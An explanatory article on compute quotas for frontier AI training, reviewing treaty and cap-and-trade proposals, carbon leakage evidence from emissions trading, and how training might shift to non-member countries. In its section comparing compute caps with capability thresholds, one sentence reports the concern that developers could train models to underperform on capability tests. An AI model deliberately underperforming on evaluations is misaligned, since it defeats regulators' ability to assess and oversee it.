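# Leakage of frontier AI training to countries outside a compute quota regime

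## Compute quotas and the countries that do not join

A compute quota regime is an agreement or law that caps the computing power licensed developers may use to train AI models in participating countries. Its supporters want to slow the development of the most capable systems, or hold it below some level, while safety work catches up. No such regime exists, so claims about its effects are inferred from proposals, economic models or policies in other fields. The closest parallel is climate policy, where emitting activity may grow in countries without a carbon price when other countries adopt one. A cap on AI training that binds only some countries could similarly lead to more training in the others.

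### What a quota would count

Developers train a modern AI model by running large amounts of text, images or other data through it, comparing its output with the desired output, and adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) so that later outputs come closer to the desired one. A training run repeats this step, often for weeks or months. The total number of arithmetic operations in the run is its training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Frontier training means runs large enough to produce models at or near the highest capability of their time.

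Computation on that scale needs a lot of equipment. The H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, can reasonably be assumed to sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy 1,000 chips for about 29 days, and a run a hundred times larger would occupy 100,000 chips for the same period. That many chips need a large building, a heavy power supply and cooling, all of which are hard to hide.

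In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026), Joel Christoph argues that a regulator could verify compute much as it measures emissions at a smokestack, because cloud companies already track and bill for the use of their chips by the hour. Any judgement of what a model can do, by contrast, is partly subjective. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes frontier AI's dependence on chips from one very specific supply chain as a significant source of leverage for anyone who wants to restrain it. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), governments could use compute to see who is building what, direct resources and enforce restrictions, but only some of the methods had reached the pilot stage and others still needed fundamental research.

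Because compute can be counted, a quota on it would be a fairly ordinary piece of regulation. The government of each member (a country inside the regime) forbids training above a certain size without a licence. Each licensee (a developer that holds a licence and must keep to its quota) receives a share of the cap, perhaps free and in proportion to past use, or perhaps at auction. Auditors then compare the licensee's declarations with chip logs, purchase records and power consumption. None of these rules apply in non-members, the countries outside the regime.

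The cap can apply to each training run or to the total compute of all licensees. A cap on each run still allows any number of runs just below it. Under a cap on the total, if licensees may trade their shares, one of them could buy enough to carry out a single run larger than any before.

### Three designs for a cap

Under Christoph's design, a regulator decides which training runs count as high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signals of capability, and caps the total compute available for them in a given period. Developers obtain tradable permits denominated in units of compute. Independent evaluations of a developer's safeguards feed into a multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits it needs. In a hypothetical example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need permits for 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a multiplier of 0.8, and for 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a multiplier of 1.5. The scheme therefore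 caps risk-weighted compute rather than actual compute, so actual training could exceed the nominal cap if most licensees earned low multipliers, though Christoph does not state this explicitly. He hopes that random audits and escalating penalties would make compliance cheaper than evasion.

Christoph mainly offers the rest of the world incentives, such as audit capacity funded by permit auctions and mutual recognition of audits. He does not discuss what happens when a developer moves a training run to a country that issues no permits.

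*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter design. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose staff want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit new training runs above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The agreement would also restrict some kinds of AI research, because better algorithms can raise capabilities without extra compute. To enforce the thresholds, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones, and forbid concentrations of more than about 16 H100s or their equivalent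 (roughly $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must extend to all countries. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause without global enforcement, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough estimates based on the state of the field in 2025. Under the draft, the coalition would apply export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement, followed by sanctions and visa bans if those controls failed. As a last resort, its members could act directly to disrupt a dangerous project.

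Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had earlier drafted a shorter treaty for a global compute cap. Its parties would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show that it followed appropriate regulations and safeguards. The parties would meet at least once a year to revise these thresholds, since the compute needed for a given level of capability falls over time.

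This treaty would do little to restrain a country that stays out. Any state may join, the parties must report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, and the ban on transfer would stop members from supplying outsiders with systems above the cap. But the treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so the cap could bind only two countries while every other country remained free to exceed it. A party could also leave on six months' notice if it judged its supreme interests to be in jeopardy.

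### Leakage, and how it differs from cheating

Leakage is the increase in a restricted activity outside a regime that the restriction inside it causes. Here the activity is frontier training and the natural unit is the FLOP. The leakage rate is the increase outside divided by the reduction inside, as a percentage. So if a quota cuts members' frontier training by 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year and causes non-members to do 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP more,

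leakage rate = (1 × 10²⁷) ÷ (4 × 10²⁷) = 25%,

and the world total falls by 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At a rate of 100% the quota would change where training happens and nothing else. The rate can also drop below zero: if the restriction led non-members to train less, perhaps because they had been building on members' work, the result would be negative leakage.

Leakage is hard to observe because it includes only the growth in non-members' training that the quota causes, so fast growth abroad does not prove that a regime leaks. Suppose that non-members' training rises from 2 × 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the year after a quota begins. If it would have risen to 4 × 10²⁷ without the quota, only 1 × 10²⁷ of the increase is leakage, and an analyst can only estimate the 4 × 10²⁷ figure. Scher and colleagues expect Chinese companies to catch up after an American pause, but most of this catching up would not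 be leakage, because those companies were already advancing. It could still defeat the purpose of the pause, so a low leakage rate does not prove that a regime works.

Borrowing the leakage rate from climate policy raises another problem. Tonnes of carbon dioxide can be added up because each one warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. Ten training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP use the same total compute as one run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the single large run will probably produce the more capable model. If that run took place outside the quota regime, it might matter far more than a leakage rate of a few per cent would suggest.

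Leakage is also different from cheating. A licensee cheats if it conceals a data centre or, in an evasion that Christoph names, splits one large run into pieces that each stay below the threshold. Leakage can happen without anyone breaking the regime's rules, as when an investor moves money from a capped developer to an uncapped one in a non-member country, which then spends it on chips. Scher and colleagues make much the same distinction. They propose inspections and chip tracking to catch covert violations, and measures against proliferation aimed mainly at states that never signed. Better audits would reduce cheating but might not reduce leakage, because the auditors have no authority where the extra training takes place.

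The distinction between a violation and leakage is unclear in some cases, most obviously that of a licensee's foreign subsidiary. A large training run by a subsidiary in a non-member country is a violation if the licence binds the company wherever it operates, but is lawful and counts as leakage if the licence covers only what happens on a member's territory. A regime would need a rule for this in its first draft, and neither Christoph's article nor the Miotti and Wasil treaty contains a clear one.

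### Where policy stood in December 2026

No government had adopted a compute quota regime by December 2026. The most prominent framework in the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was voluntary. President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its subject as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. None of its layers limits training compute, and a company could drop the commitments without moving any training abroad.

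The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026, came closer to a licensing regime. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to license AI laboratories, authorise advanced development and keep updating the threshold for what counts as advanced, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the initial threshold at 10²⁵ training operations. The bill sets no quota and would bind only the United States. Apparently to address its limited reach, the sponsors also included a call for international agreements against developing superintelligence elsewhere, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill was still in committee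 in November, and Sanders planned to revive it in January 2027.

### Compute caps or capability thresholds

Some people who want slower AI progress would rather not cap compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September 2026 and published an outline for legislation on 30 November. The outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rejects a stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and makes pacing the frontier one of five principles for a law. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei had suggested two methods in September. One would limit the compute that companies spend on capabilities research. The other would block models that reach set levels of capability without matching safety and security measures.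 He now prefers the capability thresholds. Parekh's explanation is that they reward a company for making its models safer rather than only slowing it down. The Spanish-language outlet Diario TI reports the same preference and adds that a qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei's essay gives no values.

Researchers who favour regulating AI by compute accept many of the objections to relying on it alone. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk, since some large models pose little danger and some small ones may pose a great deal. It also warns that more efficient algorithms gradually weaken the link between a given number of FLOP and the level of risk, and it recommends using compute as an initial filter. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats a threshold as a trigger for closer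 scrutiny and calls for a way to update it. A quota would rely on compute more heavily than either paper recommends, because it would use compute to limit how much training may happen and not just to select models for scrutiny.

Officials can measure compute, and companies find it hard to dispute the measurements. The fullest comparison of rules on compute use with rules based on capability or risk is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In one version of the compute rules, a company must spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. These shares are verifiable and apply equally to all frontier companies, so a government could not easily use them against a company it disliked. However, they gain most of the extra time while models are still comparatively weak, and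 the time would be worth more later. Limits based on assessed risk could be better targeted, but they need competent assessors who can withstand pressure from the companies. If limits depend on capability tests, a developer might train its models to underperform on them, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this.

Training can move to countries outside the regime under either a compute cap or capability-based pacing. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed "within a given jurisdiction", and a compute cap also applies only within a jurisdiction. Either rule forbids something, or makes it expensive, inside the regime while it remains lawful elsewhere, and money, engineers, chips and customers can to some extent cross the border. The two rules put different pressure on developers to leave.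 A licensee that has used up its compute quota cannot lawfully train more at home unless it can buy someone else's share. A developer that reaches a capability threshold can stay and improve its safeguards, so its reason to move depends on how much those safeguards cost and how far it trusts the agency to approve them.

Leakage would also be harder to measure under a capability threshold. Unlike FLOP, capability has no agreed unit that can be added up across companies, and a non-member with better algorithms might cross the threshold with less compute than members needed. Recorded training compute abroad could then grow little even as the restricted models appeared there.

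## How carbon leakage works and how large it has been

For about two decades, carbon prices have restricted emissions in some countries but not others, and economists have both forecast the resulting leakage and looked for it afterwards. Much of their work concerns emissions trading systems (ETSs). An ETS caps total emissions and divides the cap into tradable allowances, and firms must hand over one allowance for every tonne they emit. The EU's system, the EU ETS, started in 2005 and applies mainly to power stations and heavy industry. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reports that 38 ETSs were operating by 2025 and applied to about 23% of global greenhouse gas emissions. Most emissions were therefore outside any ETS, so emissions could still move to places without a cap.

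### How emissions move abroad

The most familiar channel is lost competitiveness. A European steelmaker that has to buy allowances has higher costs than a rival in a country without a carbon price. If it raises its prices, some customers switch to the rival, which then makes more steel in its existing furnaces and emits more.

A carbon price can also have the opposite effect, even within one company. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, model a multinational that makes the same product in Europe and elsewhere. In their model, the emissions of its plants outside Europe are proportional to

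c^(γ − η),

where c is the company's average cost of making one unit, γ measures how easily it can replace European production with foreign production, and η measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises. A carbon price in Europe raises c. If γ is 3 and η is 2, a 5% rise in c increases the foreign plants' emissions by about 5%. With the two values swapped, the same rise reduces them by about 5%, because the company loses more sales worldwide than it gains by moving production. Higher costs in Europe therefore cause leakage inside a company only if production is easier to move than customers are to lose.

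Relocation of new investment is slower. A company that already owns a steelworks in Europe will often keep it running despite the carbon price, because abandoning the plant is costly. It has no such cost to consider when choosing where to build its next plant, so it may build abroad even if the carbon price is too low to make it close the old one. Chen and colleagues treat this as the long-run form of lost competitiveness. They think it could have wider effects than a shift in trade, since production capacity and supply chains move with the investment.

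The fuel-price channel can cause leakage even if no factory moves. When regulated countries burn less coal, oil and gas, world prices fall and other countries can afford to burn more. How much more depends on how far fuel producers cut their output. If members cut their oil use by 100 million barrels and producers respond to the lower price by leaving 70 million barrels in the ground, non-members burn the other 30 million and the leakage rate is 30%. If producers hardly cut their output, non-members burn nearly all the oil that members saved.

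Technology spillovers can make leakage negative. A company that develops a cleaner process because of a carbon price in one country may install it in its plants elsewhere, and competitors may copy it. In Japan, firms under the Tokyo and Saitama trading systems also cut emissions at facilities that neither system regulated, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a spillover of energy efficiency. But their review contains no direct measurement of the technology channel, perhaps because new technology takes so long to spread. They also describe an income channel, in which carbon pricing changes what people in other countries earn and buy. Modellers disagree about whether this raises or lowers emissions.

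### What the models forecast

Most forecasts come from computable general equilibrium (CGE) models, which represent the world economy as a system of equations. The modeller fits the equations to production and trade data for a base year, adds a carbon price or an emissions target in some countries, and solves for the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. The modeller then calculates the leakage rate from the resulting changes in each country's emissions.

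Model estimates of leakage depend heavily on a few assumptions. The Armington elasticity sets how readily buyers replace a product from one country with the same product from another. If it is high, buyers treat Chinese and German steel as nearly equivalent, and a small difference in cost moves a lot of trade. Another assumption is how far fuel producers cut output when prices fall. Many models also hold capital fixed in its country, so new investment cannot relocate, and most ignore transport costs.

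A much-cited range comes from *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013), which pooled 310 estimates from 25 studies dating from 2004 to 2012. Typical estimates of the leakage rate were between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%. With a border adjustment (a charge on imports that matches the carbon cost domestic producers bear), the typical range fell to between −5% and 15%, with a mean of 6%. The full range was 2% to 41% without the charge and −41% to 27% with it. In a regression that separated the effects of different assumptions, a border adjustment lowered the leakage rate by about 6 percentage points, other things equal, and choosing high instead of low Armington elasticities (how readily buyers switch between domestic and imported goods) raised it by about 3. Roughly half the variation remained unexplained,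 mainly because the models differ.

These results also indicate that the fuel-price channel matters more than lost competitiveness. A border adjustment acts on competitiveness and has no effect on world fuel prices. Some leakage remains after the adjustment in most CGE models, but not in most single-industry models, which have no fuel market. Branger and Quirion attribute the remaining leakage to the fuel-price channel and note that other researchers also regard it as dominant. Cheaper fuel affects every user in non-member countries, while lost competitiveness mainly affects industries that both use a lot of energy and trade heavily, and those industries lose only about 2% of their output on average in the CGE models. However, the border adjustment takes 6 points off a mean leakage of 14, which leaves 8, only a little over half, and if the adjustment were imperfect, some of that remainder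 would also come from lost competitiveness. A compute quota would have a similar channel only if it made something that AI developers everywhere need, such as chips, cheaper for non-members.

In their newer synthesis, Chen and colleagues found higher and more varied forecasts. Across 25 modelling studies of ETSs, leakage rates ranged from about −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%, which they warn against applying to any particular system. Much of the difference from the earlier mean may come from the choice of studies. The non-CGE models in their sample often cover only energy or one carbon-intensive industry. CGE models gave rates about 17 points lower than the others, whereas Branger and Quirion found CGE estimates about 6 points higher. A single-industry model can err in either direction because it usually omits the world fuel market, which lowers the estimate, but focuses on the most exposed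 producers, which raises it.

Both reviews conclude that leakage falls as more of the world joins, but they disagree about how fast. Branger and Quirion estimate that expanding a coalition from Europe, with 15% of world emissions, to a group of industrialised countries plus China, with 71%, would lower the leakage rate by about 7 points. Chen and colleagues estimate a drop of 4.7 points for every additional 10% of world emissions, which is nearly four times as steep. It also matters which countries join, not only how much they emit. In one model that Chen and colleagues review, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's effort, because China is a huge market and an energy-intensive producer.

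### What researchers have measured

Studies of trade have found little leakage from the EU ETS. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, calculated how much carbon went into traded goods and tested whether the cost of the ETS changed these flows. They used EU administrative records and, according to their discussion paper, four measures of how strict the policy was. They found no evidence of leakage. A lack of variation between products does not seem to explain this result. Their preliminary paper, *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found that the cost of embedded carbon ranged from 0.1% to 50% of a product's price but had no statistical link to how much of the product Europe imported.

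Trade studies disagree about whether carbon leakage has occurred. Wang and Kuusi, in *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, concluded that there had been some. They applied a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and distance, to newer OECD data. Chen and colleagues call the leakage they found small, and when Chen's team pooled the trade studies that met its quality criteria, the average effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite older work which found that countries that accepted emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, increased the carbon embodied in their imports from countries without targets by about 8%.

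Dechezleprêtre and colleagues looked for leakage within multinationals, which should be the first to shift emissions abroad because they already have plants in other countries. They used the emissions that 1,122 multinationals reported by region for 2007 to 2014 to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects climate data for investors. The EU ETS regulated 261 of these companies. If the system caused leakage, Europe's share of a company's emissions should have fallen faster among the regulated companies than among the rest. The estimated difference was close to zero, even among manufacturers in the industries that the European Commission considers most at risk of leakage.

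Noisy data could produce the same null result, so the researchers calculated the largest leakage effect that their data could not rule out. Depending on the sample, this was 6% to 14% of the regulated companies' reductions in Europe. The regulated companies cut their European emissions by about 9% relative to the others in the full sample, and their emissions elsewhere showed no significant change. This is good evidence that multinationals did not simply move their emissions. But if a European company loses customers to a foreign rival, the calculation leaves out the rival's extra emissions. The 14% is therefore an upper bound on leakage within companies, and total leakage could be higher.

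*Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2025) compared regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones. A summary by the investor Mirova, published under the same title, reports that regulated firms' emissions fell by 14% in the first phase of the EU ETS and 16% in the second, with no detectable loss of output or jobs. The firms appear to have reduced their emissions per unit of output.

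The purchases of firms that use regulated products show a different picture. In *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025) sorted French manufacturers' imported inputs by whether the ETS regulates their production, and compared where the firms bought each kind between 2004 and 2019. They estimate that the ETS raised the non-EU share of the average manufacturer's regulated imports from 29.7% to 34%. Some of the increase came from firms that added suppliers outside the system. Many of the buyers did not need allowances themselves, so a study of regulated firms would have missed them.

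Coster and colleagues found a significant shift only from 2013, and Naegele and Zaklan's data ended in 2011, so both studies may be right. But an allowance cost only about €4 in 2013, which makes the timing of the shift a little harder to explain. Firms may have been preparing for a stricter system, or part of the shift may be due to something else that affected steel or chemicals in particular, such as excess capacity abroad. A rise of 4.3 points in an import share is also not a leakage rate, and Coster and colleagues caution that their analysis of one country cannot establish the effect on global emissions.

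The strongest measured effects are on investment. Chen and colleagues pooled four studies and found that ETSs significantly increased investment outside the regulated area. Regulated Italian firms set up slightly more foreign subsidiaries and produced more in them. German firms also invested more abroad, but the effect was concentrated among those with little fixed capital to leave behind. China's regional pilot systems moved investment both to other parts of China and to other countries within about three years, at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne. These studies count subsidiaries, deals or money rather than tonnes of carbon dioxide, so they show that investment moves outside the regulated area but not how much carbon leaks as a result. Two other studies of the Chinese pilots measured emissions and found that regulated firms shifted them to unregulated sister companies.

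Leakage is also visible in US electricity. California and a group of north-eastern states cap power-sector emissions, but electricity crosses state lines easily. Power companies in the north-eastern system imported more electricity from neighbouring states, mainly from efficient gas-fired plants. Because gas often replaced coal, total emissions could fall even though some moved elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found a small but statistically significant rise in coal-fired generation outside the capped areas and a larger, much less certain rise in generation from other fuels.

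### Why measured leakage has been small

Free allowances can give companies one reason not to relocate. The European Commission identifies sectors at risk of leakage, and this status affects how many free allowances they receive (Hagendorn, Hattemer and Kalantzis, 2024, *A positive trade-off*). Suppose a steelworks emits 1 million tonnes a year, receives 900,000 free allowances, and can buy or sell allowances at €20. Its bill is €2 million instead of €20 million. It still has an incentive to cut emissions, because for each tonne it avoids, it can sell an allowance for €20 or buy one fewer. If it would also lose its free allowances by ending production in Europe, moving abroad would cost it €18 million a year in lost allowances. Some researchers think the Commission has given out more free allowances than necessary.

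Allowances were also cheap. Their price fell from €24 in 2008 to €4 in 2013 and was still only about €6 in 2016, because the EU had issued far more allowances than firms needed. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues name free allocation and weak policy as the two likely explanations for their result. The low price cannot fully explain it, since emissions leaked from the Chinese pilots at $5 a tonne. Chen and colleagues suggest that the price level may matter less than other features of an economy, such as how efficiently it uses energy. Most firms in the Chinese pilots could also move to a province without a carbon price, which is presumably easier than leaving the EU.

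Relocating is expensive for heavy industry because firms cannot take their plants with them, and transport costs protect producers of bulky goods from distant competitors. In many industries, energy is a small share of total cost, or firms can pass the carbon price on to their customers. Buyers of specialised chemicals or pharmaceuticals also care about more than price. CGE models that leave out transport costs or the difficulty of replacing a supplier tend to overstate leakage through trade, although models that assume capital stays at home tend to understate leakage.

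Forecasts and measurements of leakage differ partly because the methods can detect different effects. Most of the measurements compare regulated firms or products with unregulated ones. If the EU ETS lowers the world price of coal or gas, it does so for both groups, and the comparison cancels the effect out. These studies are therefore least able to detect the largest channel in the models. A study can correctly report no leakage through trade or within companies while emissions rise elsewhere because fuel is cheaper. The measurements are strong evidence against the fear that carbon pricing would drive industry out of Europe, at least in its early years, but much weaker evidence against the total leakage rates that the models give.

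### Whether a strict cap would leak more

In the model of Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, leakage depends on the carbon price. A low price may cause a little leakage, because investing in cleaner technology is not worthwhile for firms. At a higher price, firms make that investment and use the results worldwide, so leakage can turn negative. If the price rises further, so little production remains in Europe that the investment is no longer worthwhile, and leakage becomes positive again. Data from 2007 to 2014 give some support to the middle part of this pattern, since higher prices went together with lower emissions both inside and outside Europe. But the fitted curves run up to €50 a tonne, about twice the highest price the researchers report for those years, so the data cannot show whether leakage returns or at what price.

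Simulations also leave it unclear whether deeper cuts raise or lower the leakage rate. Branger and Quirion cite two sets in which Europe cuts its emissions by 10%, 20% and 30%. The leakage rate rises from 15.3% to 17.9% and then 21% in the first set, and falls from 32% to 29% and then 27% in the second. Chen and colleagues found no significant link between the size of the cut and the leakage rate across the studies they reviewed. Even at a steady rate, though, a deeper cut means more total leakage. As the cut triples in these simulations, total leakage grows about fourfold in the first set and two and a half times in the second, but world emissions still fall further with each step.

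Better evidence comes from the years after 2017, when the EU tightened its emissions trading system (ETS). The price of an allowance roughly quadrupled by the end of 2018 and quadrupled again as the EU announced further reforms in 2020 and 2021. De Jonghe, Mulier and colleagues, in *Climate regulation, firm emissions, and green takeovers*, followed 2,207 regulated firms from 2013 to 2023 and compared those with high emissions per unit of revenue with cleaner firms in the same industry. After 2017 the dirtier firms cut their emissions by about 13% relative to the cleaner ones. The relative cut was 32% among power producers but only 5% among manufacturers. The dirtier firms' revenue did not fall, and they did not shift their acquisitions to countries outside the ETS.

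This is the most encouraging result for anyone considering a stricter cap, but the study has gaps. It covers purchases of existing foreign companies but not new foreign plants. Revenue is an imperfect measure of output, since a firm that passes on its carbon costs can earn as much while selling less. A comparison between firms in the same industry would not reveal foreign rivals taking customers from all of them equally. By 2021, the improvement in manufacturers' emissions per unit of revenue was also no longer statistically significant.

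Most importantly, many manufacturers still received free allowances during these years. In 2021 the EU reduced them for some plants, and Willemaers (2025), in *Cutting Free Allocation Cuts Emissions*, used this change as a natural experiment and found that plants that lost more free allowances cut their emissions more. His data did not include the same companies' plants outside the ETS, so he could not tell whether leakage occurred. Europe is now gradually replacing free allocation with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). The think tank Bruegel points out that the charge will not protect European producers in export markets, and expects pressure to keep free allocation. Researchers have therefore not yet observed how heavy industry responds to a high carbon price without either form of protection.

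A compute quota would probably resemble that unobserved case more than the early EU ETS. Europe began with a loose cap and tightened it over many years, whereas a quota intended to slow frontier training would have to bind soon after it began. Free permits would save licensees money but could not raise total training above the cap. Factories could also respond to the carbon price by making the same product with fewer emissions. Licensees might likewise learn to build the same models with less compute, but that would make the quota less effective at slowing them down.

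The near-zero leakage found in the first decade of the EU ETS is therefore a poor guide to leakage under a strict compute cap. The modelled range of 5% to 25% is a more cautious starting point, but it comes mostly from simulations in which countries that make up a large part of the world economy cut their emissions by about 20%. A quota that stopped the growth of a single, fast-expanding industry would be much stricter than any restriction in those models.

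## How a compute cap could move training abroad

The mechanisms behind carbon leakage have fairly close counterparts in AI, though carbon leakage rates are a poor guide to how much training a compute quota would push abroad. Production could shift if a licensee carries out its training runs abroad, or if a foreign rival trains more to serve customers the licensee can no longer satisfy. Investment could shift as money and skilled staff leave for companies without a quota. Chips take the place of fuel, and if a cap makes members buy fewer, they may become cheaper for everyone else. Nobody has observed any of these effects, so any estimate of their size has to start from assumed numbers.

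### Licensees move their runs

A training run is easier to move abroad than a steelworks because the large cloud companies already have data centres in many countries, and customers can use them remotely. According to Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, this could make it easier for the global compute market to shift to avoid a rule. If a quota covers only computing done on members' territory, a licensee that has used up its share can rent chips in a non-member country, copy its training data and code to the data centre there, and start the run from its offices at home. It can then copy the finished weights back. Its staff don't have to move, and unless members restrict the sale of models trained abroad, its customers may notice no difference.

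Copyright law has a similar weakness. In its consultation on AI and copyright, the UK government explained that copyright law applies where the copying takes place, so developers who train in other countries do not have to respect rights under UK law. A government that worries little about AI could even use the absence of a quota to attract business. Heim and colleagues compare this to Ireland's use of low corporate taxes to attract multinational companies.

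*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) coined the term "AI leakage" for companies relocating to avoid paying for FLOP allowances. To prevent this, it proposes giving each company free allowances equal to its output in FLOP, times a benchmark for the energy needed per FLOP, times an assistance factor that the regulator can raise to discourage companies from leaving. A company that doubled its computing would get twice as many allowances. This would remove much of the reason to move, but only because the scheme rewards efficiency and lets output grow. The scheme covers running models for customers but not training, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a blanket cap on development would be unrealistic and would damage research. A training quota could not use the same method, because allowances that grew with a licensee's training would no longer cap it.

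Members could instead apply the quota to companies, counting every training run against a licensee's share wherever the run takes place. There are precedents for rules that cover a company's operations abroad. The CLOUD Act of 2018, as Heim and colleagues recount, lets American authorities obtain data from American cloud companies even when it is stored abroad. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes the AI Diffusion Rule, a US rule on chip exports that the government later withdrew. It would have required the largest American cloud companies to keep at least half of their installed compute in the United States.

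A company-based quota would stop companies from avoiding it by moving training abroad if it also covered subsidiaries and any run that a licensee pays someone else to carry out. Auditors would need access to foreign data centres, and the host country might refuse it. Heim and colleagues warn that cloud companies with sites around the world can already face contradictory demands from their home and host governments.

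Even a perfectly enforced quota on licensees does not bind a foreign company that never held a licence. Such a company can still expand, buy chips and hire engineers who resign from a licensee. Preventing licensees from moving their training runs abroad may even make this easier, because the customers, staff and chip orders they would have kept by relocating become available to others.

### Rivals take over the customers

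A steelmaker that wins customers from a regulated competitor almost automatically emits more, but an AI company can serve the customers it wins with the model it already has. This requires more chips to run the model but no additional training.

A quota delays a licensee's next model, and some of the licensee's customers switch to a rival in a non-member country. The rival's revenue rises, and it expects to sell more of its own next model. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so higher expected sales can justify a more expensive run. Leakage occurs when the rival then commissions a larger run than it had planned, or an additional one.

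An invented example shows how to estimate the size of this effect. Suppose a quota cuts licensees' frontier training by 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year and costs them $20 billion in sales. Rivals outside the regime win 60% of those sales, or $12 billion, and do 10²⁶ FLOP more training for every $1 billion they gain. Their training grows by 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is a leakage rate of 30%. The result depends on how many customers would switch rather than wait or stay with an older model, and on how much of the new revenue goes into training, but nobody has good figures for either.

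*Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* makes a similar calculation for carbon. It provides simple formulae for leakage from an industry in which only some firms face a carbon price, and its illustrative estimate for steel in the EU ETS is 25–30% or much higher unless production becomes cleaner. The studies of actual trade found much less leakage, so a formula that assumes rivals can expand freely probably overstates it, at least in the short run.

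AI developers would also find it hard to expand quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at three to five billion dollars and its power needs at roughly 130 to 180 megawatts. It also cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says that only a few countries have the compute, energy supply and technical talent to train frontier models, and that data centres in most other countries lack the chips for training. A rival that relied on distilling a licensee's models or on its published research would also have less to draw on if the licensee slowed down.

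The small number of possible rivals also makes leakage harder to predict. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for compute-based rules partly because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and each does so only once or twice a year. This helps a domestic regulator, but it also means that leakage through rivals would be less gradual than in steel and cement, where hundreds of plants respond. It might be close to zero for two years and then jump because one company, perhaps with government support, commissioned one very large run.

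### Staff and investors leave

If a quota allows a licensee only one large training run a year, many of its researchers will have to wait for compute or give up their larger experiments. A company in a non-member country could offer them more chips. Investors would have a similar reason to look abroad, because a licensee that isn't allowed to train a larger model has less use for their money.

Companies have argued that much milder rules would drive AI development abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises this argument, describes the claim that researchers and investors will move to places with "regulatory clarity", which it says is often a euphemism for minimal oversight. It also cites OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage (choosing a location for its lighter rules) will drive AI development to such places. In its *Response to UK copyright consultation*, OpenAI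 told the government that investment in AI infrastructure is "only possible" in jurisdictions whose laws clearly support research and development.

These statements are weak evidence of how many people would leave, since a company that lobbies for lighter rules benefits if governments believe it may go. They also concern rules that a developer can comply with by spending money, such as on safety tests or data licences. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, these costs may be a minor reason to move. A binding quota limits compute, the main thing a frontier developer needs, and spending on compliance can't restore it. So even someone who doubts the industry's complaints about ordinary regulation can expect a strict quota to drive some people and money abroad.

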